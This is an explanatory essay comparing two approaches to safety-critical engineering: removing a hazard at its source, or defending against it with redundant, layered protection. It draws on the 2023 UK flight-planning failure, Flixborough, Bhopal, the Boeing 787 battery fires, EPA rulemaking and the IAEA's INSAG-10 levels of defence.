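# Removing a hazard at its source or defending against it with redundant layers: a design choice in safety-critical engineering

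## The design choice and a case that shows every option

Safety-critical engineering is the design of systems such as chemical plants, aircraft, railway signalling and air traffic control, whose failure can injure people or do other serious harm. Designers often depend on a component that handles nearly every input but fails on a few. They can remove whatever makes those inputs dangerous, stop the inputs before they arrive, strengthen the component, install a second one, or put barriers behind it that limit the damage when it fails. These options differ in cost, in how long they take and in what can make them fail, and engineers have long disagreed about which should come first.

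The failure of the UK's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 introduces that disagreement well because nearly every option appears in it. Some were already in place that morning, and engineers added two more in the following weeks. Another, an international effort to give every waypoint its own name, had been running for over a decade.

### One flight plan

An airline must file a flight plan to cross controlled airspace. In Europe the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a standard format, adds waypoints along the route and sends the result to each country on the way. NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, runs it through a program called FPRSA-R, which extracts the UK part of the route and passes it, in an older format, to the computer that supplies controllers' screens. According to the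 final report of NATS's own investigation, FPRSA-R entered service in September 2018 and handled over 15 million plans without causing a delay.

At 08:32 on 28 August, a bank holiday Monday, the converter received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The message contained the route as the airline had filed it and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. From the longer list, the converter picked out the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace, APSOV and SITET, and searched for both in the airline's route. It found APSOV but not SITET, which the rules allow a route to omit. As it was programmed to do, it then tried the next waypoint beyond the boundary, ETRAT, which was also missing. The one after that was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's route did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, some 4,000 nautical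 miles away and near the start of the journey.

The converter now had data showing a flight that left the UK before entering it. It could not extract a UK route from this, so it raised a critical exception (an error the program has no way left to handle) and went into maintenance mode.

Six conditions had to coincide for this to happen. The route had to include two waypoints with the same name. Both had to lie outside UK airspace, one on each side of it, and the later one had to be close to the exit. The airline's own list had to contain the first and omit both the second and the true exit point. NATS concluded that the plan would have gone through if any one of these conditions had been absent. The airline had followed the rules and filed a valid plan.

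NATS had a second copy of the converter on separate hardware, with separate power and data feeds. The copy took over as intended, received the same plan, applied the same logic and also stopped. Both had stopped less than 20 seconds after the message arrived.

Recovery took about six hours because the message stayed at the head of a queue in the upstream switch, which sent it again whenever engineers restored the connection, so the system stopped after each restart. The engineers had also ruled out a single bad plan as the cause, because they had paused the flow of new messages and believed that nothing was reaching the converter. No one isolated the message until they called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, four hours in. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

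Staff had meanwhile been typing in plans by hand. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, later appointed an independent panel to examine the consequences. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) put the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour, compared with 800 in a busy hour of automatic processing. It reported that the failure affected over 700,000 people and estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

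### Hazards, copies and layers

A *hazard* is a condition or substance that can cause harm, as distinct from the probability that it will. The shared name DVL was a hazard even during the years when it caused no harm. A *demand* is anything a component must withstand or process, such as a load, a voltage, a message or a prompt. In this case, the demand was one flight plan. The distinction matters because a hazard can cause no harm through millions of demands until one has the combination of features that triggers it.

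*Redundancy* means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives the loss of one. *Diversity* is redundancy whose members differ in design, so that one fault is less likely to defeat them all. NATS had redundancy without diversity. Its two converters stood in different equipment rooms but ran the same software on the same type of machine, and the panel questioned NATS at length about why. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft answered that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware faults and broken connections, and a second identical machine is a sensible defence against those. A second, different program would have cost a great deal to develop, integrate and assure. NATS uses different programs for its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither company knew of any air traffic provider that did so for flight plans. The panel still recommended that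 NATS review its policy on software diversity.

The two converters suffered a *common-cause failure*, in which several components or layers fail from one shared cause. (The panel used the related term "common mode failure".) Both converters applied identical logic to an identical message, and a change to either the logic or the message would have kept the backup running. Frequentis Comsoft conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a message that had just stopped the primary. That would have been a much smaller change than writing a second converter. Engineers have built probability models of such joint failures because the chance of losing both copies can be very different from the product of their separate chances.

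The two converters were backed by other protections. The computer that sends data to the controllers' screens stores flight plans for the next four hours, staff can enter plans by hand, and NATS can restrict the number of flights. This is *defence in depth*, a series of layers each meant to hold if the ones before it fail. The stored plans began to go out of date at once, because flights change their routes and times, and manual entry could not keep up. NATS therefore restricted traffic from 11:00, at first to 360 flights an hour and by 13:00 to 30. That layer held, and it shared no weakness with the converters through which the bad plan could disable it too.

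### A filter, a patch and a renaming

NATS's first repair was an *input filter*, a device or program that blocks, weakens or diverts demands likely to break the component downstream of it. Its engineers set up rules in the message switch to catch any plan matching the conditions of 28 August. They could do this without the manufacturer, and the rules protected the converter from such plans while a permanent correction was being tested. An input filter works only against demands that somebody knows to look for, so a plan that stopped the converter in some other way would have passed through.

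The second repair changed the converter itself. On the night of 18–19 September NATS installed new software that does not search back beyond the point of entry into UK airspace, so a waypoint in North Dakota can no longer be used as the exit. This is *hardening*, which means changing a component so that it survives demands that used to break it. NATS had described the necessary logic in a design guide years earlier, but the manufacturer missed it when writing the code. The patch is more thorough than the filter because it corrects the search instead of recognising plans that would cause it to pick the wrong exit. But it protects only one program, and any other software that looks up waypoints by name alone will still find two places called DVL.

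*Removal at source* means changing the design so that the hazard no longer exists or is too small to matter. Here it would mean giving every waypoint in the world a unique name. NATS endorsed the aim but declined to treat it as a UK problem, because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, is responsible for the names. The CAA panel cited an estimate of over 3,000 waypoints with shared codes.

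Progress on renaming has been slow. ICAO set the end of 2011 as its target for eliminating all duplicates among the five-letter codes that identify most waypoints, and called the failure to resolve them a safety hazard. In a presentation on the Asia-Pacific region, ICAO counted 2,649 known duplicates unresolved in January 2023, and 89 resolved during 2022. At that pace the region would need about 30 years to finish. DeCouto, an ICAO official, attributed the backlog in *Update on 5LNC and ICARD* to states that had ignored the uniqueness requirement, an outdated registry that malfunctioned, and a lack of directly applicable standards. The subject was still before an Asia-Pacific meeting in May 2026 (ICAO, 2026). These figures cover only five-letter codes. DVL is one of the older three-letter codes, so even eliminating every five-letter duplicate would have left Deauville and Devil's Lake with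 the same name.

ICAO's interim rule is that waypoints with the same name should be far apart. This helps pilots and controllers, who are unlikely to confuse a waypoint in Normandy with one in North Dakota, but it doesn't help a program that compares only the letters in the names. The rule may even have contributed to the fault, because all of UK airspace can fit between two waypoints only if they are far apart.

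### The check that a rewrite removed

The panel thought that the converter should have set the bad plan aside and carried on, and it kept that view after hearing objections from NATS and Frequentis Comsoft. NATS said the converter could not do this because the error had stopped the software before it finished the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and because the software could not determine whether one plan was at fault or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt what follows.

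New evidence then supported the panel's position. In June 2024 a NATS engineer reconstructed the 2018 version of the system in a simulator and ran the French Bee plan through it. The old software sent the plan to a person for manual handling and kept processing the rest. NATS explained in an appendix to its report in July 2024 that the 2018 version had the same flawed search, but also a separate test that could detect that the result made no sense, because the exit came before the entry. NATS had not known that the test existed. In 2021 Frequentis Comsoft rewrote that part of the program to handle a new way of routing flights over Scotland and northern England, and the final version left the test out. NATS ran over 400,000 plans through the new version without a failure. Some had other arrangements of duplicate waypoints, but none had all six attributes. The CAA had not audited the change,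 which it judged unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

The lost test acted as a *monitor*, a separate part that checks a component's inputs or outputs and can block or replace them. It was a weak example because it was part of the program whose output it checked, and it disappeared when somebody rewrote that program. A monitor on a different machine, maintained separately, would have been harder to delete by accident. NATS did have separate equipment that reported whether the converters were running, but it could not block or replace individual plans.

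The discovery weakens NATS's case that stopping was the only safe course, at least for this plan. It also supports the panel's demand for a more general remedy than correcting one search. The CAA undertook to ensure that the converter can keep working when it encounters errors that nobody has specified in advance. In the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026), the minister reported that 32 of the panel's 34 recommendations were complete or part of routine practice, and that the other two were still open pending more evidence from NATS.

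Engineers could identify the missing logic by running an old version of the converter and comparing it with the new one, because people had written the converter as a set of rules. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, so nobody can search it for the line that should have caught Devil's Lake.

### What a fragility curve describes

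NATS gives the failure rate as one in about 15 million plans. That figure combines how often a dangerous plan arrives with what the converter does when it receives one. It also covers five years, although the version that could fail had been running only since the 2021 rewrite. NATS maintains that no such plan arrived before then. It had inferred this in its preliminary report from the absence of any earlier double failure, but that inference no longer works for the years before the rewrite, because the old software would have set such a plan aside without stopping.

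A *fragility curve* gives the second quantity, the probability that a component fails given the kind or severity of the demand on it. The converter in August 2023 had a very simple curve, because a plan stopped it in this way every time if the plan had all six attributes and never otherwise. For physical components, the probability of failure usually rises more gradually with the severity of the demand. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a power supply unit is subject to voltage surges of three sizes.

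| Peak of the surge | Share of all surges | Probability that the unit fails | Share × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 volts | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 500 to 1,000 volts | 9% | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Above 1,000 volts | 1% | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The third column is the fragility curve. Multiplying each entry by the share of surges in its row and adding the results gives the overall probability of failure per surge:

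P(failure) = Σ P(demand) × P(failure | demand) = 0.0114

The rarest surges account for more than half of the total failure probability. An arrester that diverts every surge above 1,000 volts is an input filter. It changes which surges reach the unit but not the curve, and it lowers the total to 0.0054. Hardening changes the curve. A sturdier unit whose two higher probabilities are half as large would fail with probability 0.006. If the original unit is moved to a stormier site, where 5% of surges exceed 1,000 volts and 86% stay below 500, the total rises to about 0.035, three times its original value, even though the unit is unchanged. A good record under one mix of demands is therefore weak evidence about performance under another, and almost no evidence about performance under a kind of demand that has not yet occurred.

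### Safety and availability

*Safety* in the narrow sense means that no harm occurs, and *availability* means that the service continues. On 28 August NATS maintained safety but lost most of its availability. It searched its radar records, flight data and safety reports and found no safety event caused by the failure. The converter had failed safe. When it could not establish a correct route, it stopped instead of passing a doubtful one to a controller.

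Stopping the air traffic control system was safe only because people could type in flight plans and aircraft on the ground could stay there. An autopilot in the last seconds of a landing has no such fallback, so losing it is itself dangerous. Even in the NATS case, discarding the plan would have been risky, because the flight was already in the air and controllers would have needed its data. The 2018 software, however, had protected both safety and availability by passing the one plan to a person and letting the others through.

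One airline representative told the CAA panel, "We need a functioning system that is safe." The panel had some sympathy with this view and asked whether giving safety overwhelming priority had slowed progress on resilience. Money may also have played a part, since NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets that year, a small fraction of what the failure cost airlines and passengers.

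NATS says its design policy is to eliminate hazards where possible, then reduce the likelihood of failure through development standards, and then rely on trained staff and fallback procedures. It adds that designing out every possible failure is neither realistic nor affordable. Most engineers would accept both statements, but they disagree about which measures to emphasize. One school, which takes its idea of inherent safety from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, holds that a designer should first try to remove the hazard and should add protection only against what remains. The other, represented most fully by the nuclear industry's levels of defence, holds that no single measure should be trusted completely and that safety must come from several independent layers.

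## The case for removing the hazard

In June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, and killed 28 people. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which escaped when a badly engineered bypass pipe failed. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, accept that the pipe was the main cause, but identify three features of the plant that made the consequences much worse. The plant held a large quantity of cyclohexane and kept it above its normal boiling point, so whatever escaped turned quickly to vapour. The control room was also close to the process. Unlike the weakness of the pipe, which was unintended, these three features were ordinary design decisions.

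Trevor Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, built a general approach on decisions of that kind. In December 1977 he gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published the following May. He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, whether safer materials would do, and whether processes had to run at such high temperatures or pressures. Designers had seldom considered the *inventory*, the amount of a material a plant holds at one time. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, quotes Kletz in Chemical Engineering Progress (2012): "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design." Kletz first called his approach "intrinsically safer", but changed the name to "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain electrical equipment.

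### Four strategies

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, divides inherently safer design into four strategies: substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify.

Substitution means replacing a hazardous material or reaction with a less hazardous one. Chemists traditionally made acid chlorides with dimethylformamide as a catalyst, but a side reaction produced a potent carcinogen. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a process that uses triethylamine instead and does not produce the carcinogen, so workers who take samples need no protection against it.

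Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material. An old method of making nitroglycerine used stirred pots that held about a tonne. Operators had to watch the temperature closely, and sat on one-legged stools to keep from falling asleep. A writer in Nuclear Engineering International thinks that most engineers, if asked to make this process safer, would have surrounded the pot with instruments, automatic valves and vents. The nitroglycerine engineers asked why the pot had to be so large, and realised that only the mixing was slow, not the reaction. They designed a small reactor in which a rapid flow of acid sucks in the glycerine and mixes with it almost at once. It holds about a kilogram, finishes in 2 minutes instead of 120, and produces about as much as the old pot. If the acid stops flowing, the glycerine stops too, without the need for a controller.

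Moderating a hazard means handling the same material under less dangerous conditions. For example, a plant can keep ammonia liquid by refrigerating it instead of pressurising it. The ammonia is just as toxic, but a leak from a cold tank at low pressure gives off vapour more slowly.

Simplification removes complexity that makes mistakes more likely. One plant found that maintenance staff had installed key relief valves backwards because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. It changed the flanges so that each valve fits only one way round. Sandia National Laboratories (2012) taught in a course on inherently safer design that simplification is not "first-order" inherent safety, because the underlying hazard remains. In this report's terms, substitution and minimisation remove the hazard at its source, moderation often does, and simplification mostly lowers the probability that a hazard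 will do harm.

In one case from the Sandia course, Dow Chemical combined several strategies at a plant it had bought in Portugal. The plant made and used phosgene, a toxic gas with which Dow had little experience. On Dow's index of toxic exposure, the plant rated 60% worse than any of the company's other European operations, and the biggest concern was a pipeline holding 7,500 kilograms of liquid chlorine. Dow switched the pipeline to chlorine gas, which cut the amount inside by 90%. It also negotiated a purer supply of carbon monoxide, which made some of the plant's cleaning equipment unnecessary. The largest single inventory on the site fell from 50 tonnes to one, and Dow reported a 46% return on its investment. These figures are Dow's own, but they explain why Kletz's followers don't accept that safety must always cost money.

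### The ranking of protections

The four strategies top a ranking of all kinds of protection. An article in Nuclear Engineering International illustrates the ranking with a plant that handles flammable liquid.

| Type | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Use a liquid that does not burn, or hold so little that a complete leak hardly matters | Nobody changing the process back |
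| Passive | Fire insulation around the equipment | The insulation staying in place |
| Active | A water spray that starts automatically | Detectors, valves, pumps and the people who test them |
| Procedural | A water spray that an operator turns on | The operator noticing and acting in time |

Each step down the table adds something that has to work when it is needed. Insulation needs no power or signal, but it can fall off, or a fitter can remove it for an inspection and forget to put it back. Automatic equipment doesn't rely on the operator, but it does rely on everyone who designs, installs, tests and maintains it. Companies often start at the bottom of the table and work up, because an extra instruction costs less than extra equipment, which costs less than a different process.

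The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Hendershot asks whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or passively protected, and concludes that the label doesn't matter if the design is appropriate. That is sensible for a designer, but the argument for removal depends on the difference between removing a hazard and containing it, and a strong reactor only contains it.

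### The argument and Bhopal

Proponents of removal argue that any protection added to a hazard can fail, decay or be switched off, whereas an absent hazard can do no harm, however badly people run the plant. They conclude that removal should come first wherever it is feasible.

Engineers who favor removing hazards at the source cite Bhopal more than any other accident. In December 1984, a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, killing over 2,000 people. Later estimates are much higher. The plant's protective equipment was not in working order. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, points out that plants around the world had similar tanks and similar protection. Their owners justified keeping so much toxic material by calculating that a release was unlikely enough.

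Kletz's school thought the tank itself held a more important lesson than the broken equipment, which was the focus of most commentary on the disaster. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, made in one step and consumed in a later one, and storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as fast as it was made, there would have been a few kilograms in a pipe instead of about 100 tonnes in a tank. After the accident, Union Carbide decided to reduce or eliminate such storage at similar plants worldwide. Ellis asks why companies so often wait for a disaster before making a change they could have made earlier.

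A calculation with invented numbers shows why the tank mattered so much. Suppose the contents of a tank overheat once every 10 years, and well-maintained protective equipment fails to contain one in 1,000 of these events. The tank will release its contents about once in 10,000 years. If neglect leaves the equipment unable to work half the time, a release will happen about once in 20 years, which is 500 times as often, even though the tank and the original safety calculation haven't changed. With only a few kilograms in a pipe, neglect would still make leaks more frequent, but each leak would be small.

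### Does added protection fail?

Protective layers can be lost. A rewrite of the UK's flight-plan converter removed a separate test, and the converter's owner did not know that the test had existed. A layer can also be in working order and still fail to prevent an accident. In 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people and put 13 others in hospital. The reactor normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch and had a disc designed to burst at 400 to relieve the pressure. By the time the pressure reached 400, the reaction was already beyond control, and the vessel failed within seconds. The reactor's designers had not understood the reaction well enough to know when relief would have to begin.

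Ellis writes that bolt-on protection "can and does fail", citing accidents in which controls had eroded over the years. We cannot infer from these accidents how often protection fails, because accident investigators rarely study plants where protection worked.

In August 2008 a vessel burst at an insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, causing a fire that killed two people. A tank of methyl isocyanate stood nearby. Engineers had foreseen an explosion close to the tank and had given it a shield against flying debris and water cannons to keep it cool. The tank survived. Murphy and Ackroyd credit this to inherent safety, but a shield is a passive barrier and a water cannon is active equipment, so the case fits the argument for added protection better. Kletz's school could reply that a second disaster was possible only because the plant was still storing a tank of the chemical released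 at Bhopal 24 years earlier.

Even committed supporters of removing hazards concede that protective layers can be very reliable. A writer in Nuclear Engineering International calls the chance that all of a reactor's protective layers fail by coincidence "negligible" and is not worried about a meltdown in the West. The writer worries more about neglect, especially in places without the money, skills or enforcement to maintain complicated equipment for decades. The writer also admits to having once thought Union Carbide incapable of an accident like Bhopal, and describes an American nuclear site where the same water pipe froze and burst twice in three years.

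The first premise is therefore strongest when a system will operate for a long time, change owners, or depend on maintenance that its designers cannot guarantee. It is weaker where operators test their protective layers often and a regulator checks that they do. The case for redundancy covers how much safety several layers can provide and how the nuclear industry arranges its levels of defence in depth.

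### What removal leaves behind

The second premise is true almost by definition, but it applies only to the hazard that was removed. Hendershot warns that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, and that any change to reduce one hazard will affect others. A solvent with a lower boiling point can help stop a runaway reaction, because boiling carries heat away, but it also gives off more flammable vapour. Pumps without seals eliminate seal leaks, but they can overheat quickly if they run dry.

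In another example, Dow stopped using water and steam as direct heating and cooling fluids in its phosgene plant after improperly dried pipes corroded and eventually let water into the process. The change made the plant safer from corrosion and leaks but introduced a new hazard, because one of the replacements was Freon 114, a chlorofluorocarbon that the Montreal Protocol restricts because it damages the ozone layer.

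Removing a hazard can also shift it to somebody else. Many water treatment works have replaced chlorine gas with bleach, which is much less dangerous to their neighbours. But bleach is made from chlorine, so the change may increase the amount of chlorine at the bleach factory, as four engineers from the consultancy AcuTech point out in *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2023). Whether the total risk falls depends on how many people live near each site, how well each is run and what is transported between them. Similarly, a company that pays a contractor to carry out its most dangerous step elsewhere moves the hazard off its own site without eliminating it.

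Some changes that make the worst possible accident less severe also make smaller accidents more frequent. Replacing one large gas cylinder with many small ones limits how much gas can escape at once, but workers then connect and disconnect cylinders more often, and gas can leak each time.

Kletz and his followers answer all of these objections by saying that they never claimed an inherently safer plant is safe, and that they chose the word "safer" for that reason. Their remedy for transferred or newly created hazards is to compare the whole life of each design, including transport, suppliers and disposal. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument less simple. "What you don't have, can't leak" appealed to engineers partly because they could see it was true without calculating probabilities. A designer who has to weigh a smaller chlorine tank in one town against a larger one in another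 must calculate them, with all the uncertainties that involves.

### When removal is impossible or too late

Sometimes a hazard cannbe removed because it is what makes the thing useful. Petrol, for example, has to burn to work as a fuel. Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model that needs related knowledge to be helpful. Hendershot replies that a refinery can still hold less petrol and use safer equipment around it. Kletz did not want to ban plants with large inventories of hazardous material, because he thought that alternatives would often prove impossible and that good design and operation could keep a necessary inventory under control.

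Students in the Sandia course compare crossing a country by land with crossing it by airliner. The airliner has far greater hazards, since it carries people 10 kilometres up at 970 kilometres an hour, with tanks full of fuel. Yet flying is much less likely to kill a passenger than driving the same distance. Airlines keep the height, speed and fuel, and reduce the risk through training, maintenance, duplicate equipment and air traffic control, which are all in the lower rows of the ranking. Inherent safety and low risk are therefore different properties, and a heavily protected hazard can be the better choice. A defender of removal can accept this and still insist that designers should first ask which hazards are necessary for the journey.

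Timing also limits how readily a hazard can be removed. Changing the reaction or the solvent costs little while the plant exists only on paper. Later, each decision fixes others, and major changes become expensive. The AcuTech engineers think people exaggerate this difficulty, and they list changes made at working plants: the relief valves that fit only one way, a cooler that lets operators take samples without risk of burns, and a refinery's relocation of its control building and offices to a remote site. Most of these are simplifications, barriers or greater distances. Few remove a major hazard from an operating plant, so they support a weaker claim than the one Kletz made for new designs.

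A new design also lacks an operating record. The Swedish PIUS reactor, which nobody has built, would sit in a pool of water containing boric acid. If its cooling failed, convection would draw that water through the core, stopping the chain reaction and carrying away the remaining heat for a week before more water was needed. A contributor to the magazine *Atom* argued against such proposals in 1989, saying that building on proven designs would bring quicker and more certain results. The writer in *Nuclear Engineering International* replied that somebody could have made the same argument to George Stephenson for breeding better horses instead of building locomotives. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an unfamiliar design can fail in ways its designers have not imagined. But the objection applies equally to new technology with plenty of added protection.

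### Two responses to one battery

Boeing gave its 787 airliner lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than the older nickel-cadmium type but contain a flammable liquid. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another 787 battery failed in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the American fleet.

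Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when both incidents had happened. At Boeing's rate the expected number of events in that time was

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

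and there were two. The observed rate was at least one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to fix a rate precisely. But if events had occurred independently at Boeing's rate, the chance of two or more would have been roughly 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three overheating events in under 250,000 hours, which is still about 120 times the estimate. It traced the error to the method, because Boeing's calculation had used the failure records of similar batteries, and the board thought this was probably inappropriate.

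The original battery had four layers of protection, all against overcharging, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites ‘Thermal Runaway’ in Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. The Boston fire began instead with a short circuit inside one cell. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that such a short would make only that cell vent and would not start a fire, as AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reported. But the heat spread to the other seven cells. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the version it tested differed from the one the FAA certified.

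Boeing kept the lithium-ion chemistry but changed the battery to limit the spread of heat between cells, put it in a stainless steel enclosure and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA required the changes in April 2013. In Kletz's ranking, the enclosure and duct are passive protection. In January 2014, a cell in a redesigned battery vented on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage did not spread through the battery.

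Airbus had planned to use lithium-ion main batteries in its new airliner, the A350. In February 2013, with the 787 still grounded, it chose nickel-cadmium for the first A350s it would deliver. This was substitution, because the liquid in a nickel-cadmium battery is mostly water and doesn't burn. Some hazard remained, since nickel-cadmium batteries can also overheat. They are also heavier for the same energy. Airbus made the change largely to protect the delivery schedule and had not adopted Kletz's view. It maintained that its lithium-ion design was safe and planned to return to lithium-ion on later A350s.

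Unlike the four original layers, both responses could work without anyone knowing why a cell had shorted. A steel box contains a fire inside it whatever the cause, and a battery without flammable liquid cannot feed one. The two responses differ in the maintenance they require. Boeing's enclosure must stay sealed and its duct must stay clear for as long as the aircraft flies.

FlightGlobal quotes the board's conclusion that Boeing had failed to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice. The board did not call the use of lithium-ion a mistake. Better protection also dealt with the problem, once people understood what it had to withstand. The case therefore gives more support to the first premise, that added protection can miss the event that matters, than to the conclusion that removal should come first.

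### Requiring companies to look

Kletz complained in 1977 that designers did not ask whether they needed the hazard, and some still do not. In 2012 a steel pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, failed from a type of corrosion the company already knew about. The escaping vapour surrounded 19 people, who got out shortly before it ignited. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board thought a more resistant alloy might have been an inherently safer choice, and they found no thorough written analysis of that option.

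One remedy is to make such an analysis mandatory. New Jersey and Contra Costa County, where the Richmond refinery stands, already require companies to review inherently safer options for certain hazardous substances. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to adopt a national requirement in 1996, reasoning that safety teams already proposed such changes when opportunities arose and that a formal search would add nothing.

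In 2024 the EPA changed its position and required companies to carry out a "safer technology and alternatives analysis" for the most strictly regulated processes in oil refining, coal products and chemical manufacturing. Some plants also had to assess whether the alternatives were practicable and put measures into effect.

In February 2026, the EPA proposed to withdraw most of this. According to JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, existing processes would no longer need the analysis. The consultancy Kenexis' *EPA RMP Update* adds that companies would have to make only an initial evaluation, and only for new processes in the strictest category.

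EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that, under the 2024 rule, initial evaluations of alternatives would cost industry $18.5 million a year, studies of practicability $27 million, and putting the measures into effect $168.7 million. The last figure is about 70% of everything the EPA expects its proposal to save. These estimates show that the disagreement is over implementing alternatives, where the qualification in Kletz's conclusion, "where feasible", becomes a dispute about who pays.

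Both sides cite accident figures. The EPA says accidents reportable under its programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the new rule could have had any effect. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a watchdog group, cites accident reports to the Chemical Safety Board, which rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 last year, according to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*. The two counts come from different reporting systems and cover different years, and neither can show whether searching for safer alternatives prevents accidents. Comparing plants in New Jersey and Contra Costa County with similar plants elsewhere would provide better evidence.

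The withdrawal was still a proposal on 7 August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane described it in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The 2024 version remains in force until the EPA issues a final rule, although many of its main requirements do not start until 2027. The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) notes that every administration since Obama's has amended the programme, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it. A redesigned process may run for decades, but a company deciding whether to redesign one cannot be sure that the requirement to consider a safer process will last until the next election.

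## The case for redundancy and layers

Kletz asked designers whether they needed the dangerous material in their plants. A nuclear power station does, because the reaction that heats the fuel also makes it intensely radioactive. The fullest statement of the case for layered protection is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually called INSAG-10, by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. It acknowledges that advanced reactors will not contain less radioactive material for the power they produce, and concludes that successive layers of protection must remain the basis of their safety.

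Designers also cannot remove a hazard that nobody has thought of. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, recounts that the aviation industry had never considered ash, and thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The three spare engines did not help, but the crew survived because the aircraft was high enough to glide out of the cloud, where the engines restarted. Height protects against almost any loss of power, whatever the cause. Proponents of layers want some protections like this behind the ones that address known hazards.

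They also doubt that anyone can show a single protection to be good enough. Suppose a protection may fail no more than once in a million demands. To support that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 million successes in a row. Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would meet the same target, because

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

and about 300 successful tests of each layer would support the claim, though with somewhat less confidence in the combined result. INSAG-10 makes the same argument for reactors. If a plant has several independent levels of defence, each component needs only moderate reliability, and operators can learn from experience how often it fails. If the plant relies on one or two, the components must be so reliable that hardly any failures occur from which to estimate a rate. The whole argument depends on the layers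 being independent.

### Five levels

INSAG-10 arranges protection in five levels, each of which takes over when the one before it fails.

| Level | What has already gone wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Cautious design, sound construction, maintenance and training keep the plant in normal operation |
| 2 | The plant has left normal operation | Control and limiting systems bring it back, and inspections find equipment that is wearing out |
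| 3 | An accident that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe | Dedicated safety systems protect the core from damage |
| 4 | An accident worse than the designers planned for | Staff use whatever equipment still works to cool the core and protect the containment building |
| 5 | A significant release of radioactive material | Authorities shelter or evacuate people and restrict food |

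In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers keep the radioactive material in: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. The levels of defense exist mainly to keep those barriers intact.

The most important change comes between levels 3 and 4. Designers build level 3 systems to handle a list of assumed accidents, each representing a group of similar events. They install several copies of the equipment, separate the copies with distance or walls, vary the designs and automate the first response so that it doesn't depend on a hurried operator. Level 4 covers accidents outside that list, such as the loss of every copy of a safety system. Most accidents take a long time to progress from the first fault to severe damage, so trained staff have time to work out what has happened and improvise, for instance by pumping in fresh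 water from any available source.

The scheme developed partly in response to accidents. Early versions had three levels. The core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led the industry to plan for accidents beyond those it had assumed and for off-site emergencies. Supporters can see this as evidence that the industry learns from experience, though critics can reply that it had also thought the earlier layers sufficient.

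INSAG-10, like Kletz, puts prevention first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions. It also includes two rules that respond to the complaint that layers encourage carelessness. A plant must not keep running with one element of its defences missing on the grounds that the others remain, and its owner must not use emergency measures to excuse a deficient design. These rules address Kletz's worry about neglect only if someone enforces them.

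If the steel pressure vessel around the core burst suddenly, no independent level of defence could be relied on to deal with it. INSAG-10 therefore calls for careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength. These measures strengthen the vessel and catch deterioration early, but the plant still depends on this one component not failing.

### Principle or calculation

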